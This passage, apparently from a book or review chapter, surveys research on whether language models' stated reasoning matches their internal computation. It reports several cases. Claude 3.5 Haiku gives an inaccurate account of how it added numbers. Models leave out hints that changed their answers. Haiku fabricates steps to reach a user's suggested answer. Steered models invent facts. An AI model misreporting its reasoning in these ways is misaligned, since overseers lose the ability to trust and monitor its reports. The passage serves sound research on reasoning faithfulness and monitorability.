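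The results also show that the proposal is too strict. If a model had no information about the ones when it wrote the hundreds digit, it could not distinguish the last two types of sum. If it added a carry 70 per cent of the time, for example, it would get at most 70 per cent of one type and 30 per cent of the other right, so the two scores could not add up to more than 100 per cent. Mistral's add up to 148 per cent and Gemma's to 174. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma tends to add a carry in uncertain cases, but that would lower its score in the last row by as much as it raised the score in the row above. Both models must have had some information about the ones, though not enough to answer reliably.

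The probe results are consistent with this. While Mistral and Gemma-2 were producing the hundreds digit, probes at every layer identified the ones digit still to come less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They identified the tens digit considerably more often.

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-9B uses what it has computed about the tens when it writes the hundreds digit. In sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the states of neurons associated with the tens digit with their states from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. The probability that the model would start its answer with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. So Gemma works out whether the tens produce a carry before it writes the hundreds digit, even though it writes the tens digit afterward. The earlier text depends on a computation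 about the later text, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it.

Llama 3 has difficulty in a different place because each token can hold three digits. When it adds two three-digit numbers, it has to produce the entire sum at once, and probes could read all three digits. But it writes the answer to 111,382 + 111,634 as two tokens, "223" and "016". In sums like this, a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds to reach the first token, and Llama often got the last digit of that token wrong. It did well when the carry came directly from the hundreds.

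This is a limitation of the open models from 2023 and 2024 that Baeumel and colleagues tested, when those models answer without writing out any steps. Baeumel and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of language models, but the two-layer models trained by Quirke and colleagues also write from left to right, and they resolve much longer chains of carries before writing the first digit.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer

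Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's own account of an addition with an attribution graph of it. Their graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main routes. One route starts with features for the approximate size of each number, which activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other starts with features for the last digits, which activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which in turn activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together they favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

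The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Haiku also uses it in text that contains no written sum. For example, it helps to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which confirms that the feature affects the last digit of the output.

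The researchers then asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered "95", and they asked how it had got that. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so Haiku had not switched to the schoolbook method.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contains no carry and no addition of 3, 5 and 1. It also gives no reason to think the ones came first, because the model computes the rough size and the last digit along parallel routes. Haiku presented the schoolbook rule as a record of its steps, but the rule is at best weakly equivalent to what the model does.

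The graph is stronger evidence that the two routes were present than that a carry was absent. It is pruned and describes a stand-in for Haiku, so it could have omitted a small contribution from a carry. Even then, the reply would not accurately describe the main computation.

### Why a model would describe the schoolbook method

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a difference between how a model learns to add and how it learns to explain addition. A model is trained to predict the next token in text. When the text is "36 + 59 = 95", training strengthens any internal process that raises the probability of "95", whether or not a person would recognise it as a method. When the text is a teacher's explanation, the model learns to predict the teacher's words, which describe carrying the 1. This training never compares the explanation with the features that produce the model's own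 answers.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this. It is plausible, but one conversation can't confirm it. A direct test would be to change how the model adds and then ask it again to explain its method. If researchers suppressed the feature for 6 + 9 and Haiku gave a different answer but the same kind of explanation, the explanation would not depend on that part of the process. If the explanation changed to fit the new process, the model would have some access to its own steps.

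People also give explanations that do not match what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with shared ideas about what would be a sensible cause. They noted that outside observers often give the same explanations. Haiku's reply fits this pattern, since anyone who had never seen the model's internal states would probably have given it too.

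In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more favourable account of verbal reports, arguing that people can report what passes through their short-term memory, especially while doing a task or immediately afterward. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by the schoolbook rule holds the 15 and the carried 1 in mind and can mention them in order. But they can't describe how seeing 6 + 9 brought "15" to mind, and they are likely to guess if asked.

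Models may have a similar division between results they can report and operations they can't. When Sonnet 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed intermediate results such as 21, but not the addition that produced 21. If what a model can report about itself comes from the part of its state that the lens reads, the model might correctly report that it found 21 before 42 but make up how it found 21.

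To test this, researchers would need runs in which a model reaches the same answer by different routes, such as adding first in some and multiplying first in others, and check whether its reports change with the route. Checking whether the model can name an intermediate result isn't enough, because a model that names 21 and 42 in the right order may only be taking that order from the written expression.

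A model trained on correct descriptions of its own circuits could learn what such circuits are usually like and repeat that, just as it now repeats the schoolbook rule. Researchers could check for this by training a second model on the same descriptions. If the second model described the first one's computations as accurately as the first did, the descriptions would give no evidence that the first had access to its own steps.

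## Testing written reasoning by altering prompts and text

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition of 36 and 59 after it answered, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and might affect it. Researchers can test this without seeing a model's internal states, either by adding something to the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it, or by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

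### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. In a hint test, researchers ask the question again and add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model now answers A, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers look for a mention of the hint in the chain of thought.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed answers to authority figures or gave the models example questions whose answers followed a pattern. Both methods changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought mentioned neither. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left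 out the hint were longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suspects that models suppress the information, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

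Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested models in a setting closer to their use as agents that look things up with tools. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns the user's political leaning from either the user's message or the result of a tool call. This information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history.

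The study's main measure is the share of preference-following answers whose chain of thought states a decision to follow the preference. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and 30 of those 50 have chains that state the decision, the rate is 60 per cent. In all 15 models, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the same text came from a tool instead of the user. It was also lower for raw material than for summaries. The models probably understood the raw material, because each of the 11 the researchers checked could identify the preference in it more than 80 per cent of the time.

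The study's evidence on causation is weaker because an answer can match the preference by chance when there are two sides to choose from. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model had already taken a firm position without the cue.

### Missing causes and misordered steps

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint omits a cause, which is a different fault from giving steps in the wrong order. Suppose the Dallas question comes with a false hint that the answer is Houston. One model writes, "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is its largest city, Houston." It fails the hint test because it doesn't mention the hint that led it to the false premise. Yet it may have used Texas to get to Houston, as it wrote. Another model writes, "The hint says Houston. Dallas is in Texas, and so is Houston, so that fits." It passes the test, but it may have copied "Houston"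 from the hint without using Texas.

The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment by Turpin and colleagues as a test of a simple picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. The experiment compares cases with different hints but roughly constant reasoning, so it counts against this picture only to the extent that the reasoning is constant. As the first model shows, a hint can change the argument a model writes without being mentioned in it, and the answer may still depend on that argument.

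*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more generally to calling a chain unfaithful because it omits a hint. The label assumes that a model's internal computation can be described as a step-by-step narrative. The objection is good when several processes run in parallel, but someone who needs to know whether a hint influenced a medical diagnosis will still want the chain to mention the hint.

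### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter assistant model wrote for eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, asking for the answer each time. In another, they had a language model put a mistake into one sentence, let the assistant continue from there, and then asked for the answer.

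In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of the whole population that has at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and got the right answer, 7.2 per cent. When the inserted mistake changed 24 per cent to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

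The researchers summarised the first test by plotting how often the answer after each cut matched the answer after the full chain, and measuring the area over the curve. The area is 0 if the model gives the same answer wherever they cut the chain, and it grows as more answers differ. They calculated a similar area for the inserted mistakes. The table shows four of the eight tasks.

| Task | Area, cutting short | Area, adding a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
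|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 per cent of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model's answer can depend on the written reasoning without being much more likely to be correct.

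When the researchers replaced the chain of reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise on any task, so the extra forward passes alone did not explain the benefit of writing out the steps. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference, which suggests that the model used the content of the text rather than a code hidden in its wording.

On seven of the eight tasks, the chain of thought changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines this trend, because high accuracy can look like unfaithfulness on this measure. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time both with and without a chain, its two answers must agree in at least 90 per cent of cases, whatever role the chain plays.

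### When models follow a mistake

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied how task difficulty changes the effect of such mistakes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer, with its original accuracy in brackets.

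| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed more mistakes on tasks that were harder for them. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where every question has the same format. The rate at which Gemma followed mistakes ranged from 7.5 per cent on high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent on questions about global facts.

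The researchers had made different kinds of changes to different tasks, which could have produced the trend across columns, so they tried the same kind on easy and hard problems. Altering a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 64.5 per cent of the time on harder, multi-step arithmetic. In their statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the kind of change for only 0.8 per cent. The second figure understates the importance of the kind of change, because verbal changes such as a confident false claim led to a wrong answer only 18.6 per cent of the time on the same hard arithmetic.

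Researchers learn more from an edit that changes the model's answer than from one that leaves it the same. Suppose a model has written "Dallas is in Texas" and researchers change "Texas" to "Ohio". If the model continues with "so the capital is Columbus", its later computation must have used the edited word, so Austin was not already fixed as the answer before the edit.

If the model still answers "Austin" after researchers change "Texas" in its written reasoning, it may have chosen Austin before it wrote anything. It may also have worked out Texas again from "Dallas", which is still in the question, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. In the last two cases, the model may well have relied on the written word "Texas" until the researchers changed it.

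Jia and Mu used a language model to judge whether continuations openly corrected the mistake or silently passed over it. Among continuations that did not follow the mistake, the share judged silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on the judge's instructions. The counts of wrong answers did not depend on those instructions, so they are more reliable, though probably too high for BIG-Bench Hard. When people checked a sample of BIG-Bench Hard answers that an automatic rule had counted as following the mistake, they disagreed with the rule in 40 per cent of cases.

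A low rate is hard to interpret because a model that corrects mistakes in the text may still need the text to reach its answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill followed only 2.7 per cent of the mistakes on MMLU, although it could answer only about half the questions. Jia and Mu suggest that its training on long reasoning taught it to check its steps.

A changed answer shows that the text can determine the answer, but not how much the text contributed in the original run. The model follows "Ohio" when the text says "Ohio", but when the text said "Texas", the model might also have had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku did.

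The timing of the mistakes is also inconclusive. Gemma followed 33.5 per cent of mistakes placed a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5 per cent of those placed three quarters of the way through. The rate might have dropped because Gemma's answers became more settled as it wrote, but later mistakes also left fewer steps in which to go wrong.

### Steps that matter and steps that look important

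Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured every step in a chain without inserting anything false. At each point they let the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They call the effect of a step its advantage:

advantage = *P*(original answer | text including the step) − *P*(original answer | text before the step).

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the probability of its eventual answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. The wording of the two remarks does not suggest such a difference.

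The researchers call a step consequential if they are at least 95 per cent confident that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In a test set of maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, only 1.8 per cent of steps were consequential. The researchers asked larger language models to identify these steps from the text. The best of them scored about a ninth of what a perfect judge could achieve given the random error in the measurements.

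Models trained for the task did better, mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61 per cent. In correct solutions, the figure was 8 to 16 per cent, against a ceiling of 72 per cent. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a solution. They add that the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the statement of the final answer, which is easy to find.

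A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose a model always solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 correctly by writing 21, then 42, then 49. The probability of 49 is 100 per cent both before and after it writes "21", so that step has zero advantage. Yet if researchers changed "21" to "22", the model might continue to 44 and 51. Researchers can use advantage to find when an outcome becomes predictable, and edits to test whether later text depends on a step. Du and colleagues make the same distinction with a logical expression whose parts a strong model always evaluates correctly.

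They go too far, however, when they say that problems with a high probability of success from the first step are "effectively solved" before the response begins. Each of the 50 continuations contains its own reasoning, so a model that needs to write 21 and 42 every time, and always does so correctly, would score as high at the start as one that already had the answer.

In their version of a hint test, they gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its reasoning chains contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15 per cent when the prompt suggested an answer. The hint usually made the outcome predictable before the model began to reason, even when the model mentioned the hint in its chain. The same caution applies here, because the model could have taken the answer straight from the hint or written an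 argument for it every time.

### Which answers researchers count

Jia and Mu kept only questions the model had answered correctly before they changed anything. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines how this kind of selection affects scores.

They used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier results. They gave a model the original problem and, separately, a version with one intermediate value changed. Let *C* mean that it solved the original correctly, and *A* that it gave the right new answer after the change. The difference between the score on correctly solved problems and the score on all problems is

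*P*(*A* | *C*) − *P*(*A*) = Cov(*A*, *C*) ÷ *P*(*C*),

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if *A* and *C* tend to occur together. The formula needs no assumptions about how the model works, and the difference is zero for a model that solves every problem.

The model GLM-5.3 solved 51.5 per cent of 1,000 original problems. It gave the right new answer for 58.1 per cent of the problems it had solved, about 43 per cent of those it had not, and 50.7 per cent overall. The rate for solved problems was 7.4 percentage points above the overall rate. For three other models, this difference was 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point difference was statistically significant. Problems with fewer changeable steps were easier in both versions, and the number of such steps accounted for 42.8 per cent of the difference in GLM-5.3.

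Part of the effect may come from the way it is measured. Pan and Pan present the changed version as a new problem instead of editing the model's own text, so a model that is good at this kind of arithmetic will tend to get both versions right. The score therefore measures skill as well as any dependence on written steps. The formula can still be used for other tests, but the 7.4-point figure does not apply to them. In Jia and Mu's study, the selection of questions removed a larger share of the hard ones than of the easy ones, and it could have made models seem either more or less likely to follow mistakes.

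In their hint tests, Chen and colleagues counted only cases where the hint changed the answer, so the 25 per cent figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet applies only to those. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76 per cent of cases with a misleading cue, and that many did not mention the cue then either. Leaving it out is less serious in those cases because the cue did not change the answer.

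### Tasks that require written steps

A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down. If the hint instead gives the answer as the result of a long calculation, the model may have to write out the calculation to get the answer, so a reader can see that it used the hint. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found chains of thought to be more faithful when the model needed them to complete the task.

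*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends the same view. It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses when a task requires it to remember results or plan several steps. METR repeated some of Anthropic's hint tests with hints that were harder to use, and found that chains were almost always faithful when the model needed them. The argument is consistent with the limited depth of a forward pass, since a model has to write down intermediate results when a computation is too long for one pass.

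Experiments that edit the written reasoning mostly find that it affects a model's answer more when the task is harder. Lanham and colleagues gave models sums of 2 to 16 numbers, and the written reasoning changed the answer more often on the harder sums. Gemma and Llama also followed mistakes in the edited text more often on tasks that were harder for them.

But whether a task requires written steps depends on the model. On the same sums, written reasoning changed the answers of larger models less often. A developer who has shown that one model needs written steps for a calculation would therefore have to repeat the test on its successor.

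A model that needs a chain of thought may not need every step in it. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model might need to write down 42 but be able to compute it from the expression in one forward pass. If it also writes "21" because textbooks show that step, its answer depends on the chain as a whole but not on that step. Researchers could test this by changing "21" and checking whether the model still writes "42", although a model that does so might have repaired the mistake, as with Texas.

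## Whether the answer is formed before or during the written reasoning

A model that writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin" may use the first half of the sentence to work out the answer, or it may have computed the answer before writing the first word. The text is the same in both cases. Editing the written reasoning can show whether it affects the answer, but a model that follows the edit may still have computed an answer beforehand. Researchers therefore check whether the answer is already present in the model's internal states at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything.

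### Sums that models solve as they write

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, built arithmetic problems for this purpose. In the main version the answer is *a* = *k* ± *b*, where *b* = *d*₁ ± *d*₂ and all values are single digits. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and three worked examples teach the model to write

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6.

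The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sum appearing in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 goes with 5. They counted a value as computed at the first token where a probe on some layer was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the best probes before the chain of thought identified B 50.5 per cent of the time and A 17.9 per cent. Inside the chain, they identified B every time and A at least 97 per cent of the time. B passed the threshold in the equation "B = 5" and A in "A = 6". In three-step problems, the values passed it in the order the chain gave them.

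Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, gave similar results. Across all nine models, probe accuracy before the chain ranged from 28.9 to 67.4 per cent for B and from 17.8 to 26.0 per cent for A. For five models, accuracy for A was exactly 17.8 per cent, which is probably what a probe scores by always guessing the most common answer.

Kudo and colleagues then copied internal states from one problem's run into another's to see whether the model would give the first problem's answer. Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer when the states came from the chain of thought, but hardly ever when they came from the problem statement. When the model wrote "B = 5", it relied on the equation "B = 2 + 3" in its own chain rather than the same equation in the problem. The researchers conclude that models compute their answers while writing, and that the chain faithfully reflects the computation.

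The copying experiment supports only part of this. The chain repeats every equation from the problem, and the researchers kept the written text fixed up to the token they measured. A model that already had B could still work it out again from the equation it had just written, so changing the earlier state would make no difference. The claim that B did not exist earlier therefore depends on the probes, which were right about B half the time, far more often than chance.

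### Yes-or-no answers that are readable early

Other researchers found answers before the chain. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One question was whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sport. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers saved the internal state at the colon. Their probe is a single direction,

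*w* = average state before a "yes" − average state before a "no",

where "yes" and "no" are the answers the model eventually gave after its chain. They scored new questions by how closely the state pointed in this direction. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

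| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

Logical deduction had the lowest or nearly the lowest AUC in every model, and chain of thought generally helped most on that task. Cox and colleagues infer that models compute their answers to logical deduction questions during the written reasoning, but often compute their answers to the other tasks before it.

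The row for anachronisms suggests that an answer can be readable before it is final. The model's accuracies with and without a chain differ by about 12 points, so its answers must differ on at least that share of the questions. Yet the state before the chain predicted the answer after the chain almost perfectly. The two prompts differ in their instructions and examples, which may account for some of this. The early answers were also easy to overturn. When the researchers replaced a correct chain with one supporting the opposite answer, more than half of the anachronism answers flipped in every model. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis, however, changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually did not need the chain to reach the same answer.

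The researchers tested whether *w* affects the answer by adding multiples of *w* to the model's states as the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. This flipped more answers than adding random vectors of the same size. In one example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the steered answer. In others, it stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

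However, Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the answer. When the model stated true facts and then a false conclusion, the steering may simply have changed the last few words. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot show that an answer already present at the colon determined the outcome. They also had little success steering a reasoning model, although they could partly read its answers early.

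Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that had to decide whether to call a tool such as a weather service. Probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC dipped early in the reasoning, about 5 per cent of the way through, and approached 1 by the end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

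Steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of the decisions, according to the paper's abstract. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the lowest rate was 11 per cent. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume set to 100. On one benchmark, two language models judged how Qwen3-4B had justified such switches to calling a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they judged that it had invented facts or intentions.

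Here too, the steering continued while the model wrote. The probe results also have a simpler explanation than an early decision. The probe may be detecting that no tool fits the request, which predicts that the model won't call one because it will normally take that mismatch into account when it reasons. A probe cannot distinguish such a reason for a decision from the decision itself. Cox and colleagues interpret their own probes similarly, as detecting general concepts such as "implausible" that imply an answer in context.

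### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer clearly came before its steps. They asked Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and told it that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine is 0.8 and that 5 times this is 4, so the answer is 4. The cosine is about 0.755, and 5 times this rounds down to 3.

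The attribution graph traced the 0.8 to the user's suggested answer of 4 and to the later multiplication by 5. Haiku had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to that answer. The 0.8 therefore depended on the 4, although the text gives 0.8 first and derives 4 from it. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

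This is stronger evidence about order than a probe provides, because it shows that the written step depended on the answer. But Haiku only had to copy that answer from the user, so the case does not show that models calculate their own answers before writing steps to match.

### Text written after the answer has settled

An answer that the model forms while writing may still be complete long before the writing ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If *p*ᵢ is its confidence in its answer after sentence *i*, the gain from that sentence is

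Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁,

and the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest gain. Because the model has to answer at once, it can't write the remaining steps first, as it could in the continuations that Du and colleagues measured.

On a set of competition maths problems, the largest gain in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged in a single sentence. On average this happened after 43 to 68 per cent of the chain, depending on the task. In Google's Gemma 4 26B, it often happened after only 13 to 23 per cent. The rest of the chain contained many expressions of doubt and attempts to check the result but hardly affected the answer.

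The researchers also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains for harder competition problems. They either changed numbers after the boundary and kept the whole chain, or changed numbers up to the boundary and dropped the rest.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes up to the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

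Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the computation without influencing it. This claim is too strong, since more than a quarter of the answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. The comparison is also uneven, because a model with errors only in the later text could still use the correct steps before them.

The study excluded every problem that the model could solve without a chain of thought, so the answers it covered formed during the writing. Its results therefore don't show that models have answers before the chain begins. This is consistent with the findings of Kudo and colleagues, but in this study a chain can also continue for many steps after the ones that produce the answer.

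*Reasoning Theater* (2026), by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, compared what probes could read inside the model at each point in a chain with what a reader could tell from the text. The probes could read the final answer before the text mentioned it, to a degree that depended on the difficulty of the task. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty. Some written reasoning records a real change of answer. In the same study, chains in which gpt-oss-20b first became confident of a different answer were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final one (688 tokens compared with 306).

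### A copied digit that probes miss

Most of these studies take a successful probe as a sign that the model has the answer, and Kudo and colleagues also take a failed probe as a sign that it doesn't. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that both inferences can be wrong, even for a digit that the model only has to copy from the question. The paper is a preprint, last revised in November 2026, by a single independent researcher.

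Merin took word problems and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the copies in a later internal state must come from that digit. Roughly, the state at the last token of the prompt is

*h*(*q*, *d*) ≈ *c*(*q*) + *v*(*d*),

where *c* depends on the question *q* and *v* on the digit *d*. Subtracting the average of the ten copies removes *c*, which they share, and leaves the effect of the digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit in types of problem it had not seen. Its average accuracy was between 79 and 88 per cent in three models, and in a fourth, Ouro-1.4B, it was right at least 92 per cent of the time at every stage Merin tested. A standard probe, which sees only one prompt at a time, managed 12 to 27 per cent, where guessing gives 10. Even after training on more than 45,000 questions, it reached at most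 52 per cent.

The digit is hard to find because its effect is small. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation among the ten copies was 5 to 7 per cent of the variation among questions. A new question also shifts the state in ways that a standard probe has not been trained to discount. A probe that can miss a digit known to be present can also miss an answer.

Successful probes are also ambiguous. A probe that appears to find B = 5 may be using traces of the 2 and the 3, without the model having added them. Every word or number that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including the colour of some park benches in an added, irrelevant sentence.

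### Five tests for a computed value

Merin proposes five tests to determine whether a state contains a result that the model has computed, such as the sum of two digits.

1. *Compare it with copies.* Train a second probe on nothing but the two digits, in separate codes, and measure how well it predicts the sum. A state that only holds copies of the digits can't support a better score than this, so only the excess counts.
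2. *Change the operation.* Give the model matching problems that require the difference instead of the sum. Its states should then contain more information about whichever result the problem needs.
3. *Compare it with mere mixing.* Networks combine their inputs in many ways that make sums and differences partly readable even if the model computes neither. Simulate such mixtures and require a stronger result than any of them produces.
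4. *Compare it with other combinations of the inputs.* This shows whether the sum stands out, but does not affect the verdict.
5. *Test whether the model uses it.* Replace the part of the state that represents the sum with the corresponding part from another problem, after removing anything that represents the copied digits. Then check whether the output changes.

The second test measures how much of the variation in the states each result explains. Let *D*₊ be the share explained by the sum minus the share explained by the difference, in problems that require the sum, and *D*₋ the reverse in problems that require the difference. Then

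*I* = (*D*₊ + *D*₋) ÷ 2.

A model that represents sums more strongly on every problem has a positive *D*₊ and an equally negative *D*₋, so *I* is zero. Merin compares *I* with *N*, the average share explained by the result that each problem needs. The highest ratio of *I* to *N* in 420 simulated mixtures was 0.19, below the minimum of 0.30 that Merin requires.

Merin also tried the tests on cases where the right verdict was known. In one trial, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country where a given city is located, a question of the same form as the Dallas example. At the city's name, replacing the representation of the country with that of another country produced the other country's capital in 79 per cent of cases. At the last token of the prompt, the country was readable 92 to 100 per cent of the time from layer 12 onward, but replacing it there changed nothing, so the model used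 the country only from the position of the city's name.

The operation test did less well. An early version failed to recognise a value that the model was about to write, so Merin replaced it. In small transformers trained for the purpose, the new version gave a positive result wherever the value was present, whether or not the model used it. It also gave a positive result in one of 270 simulations that contained no such value. A positive result is therefore evidence that the value is present, but only the fifth test shows that the model uses it.

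### The arithmetic problems again

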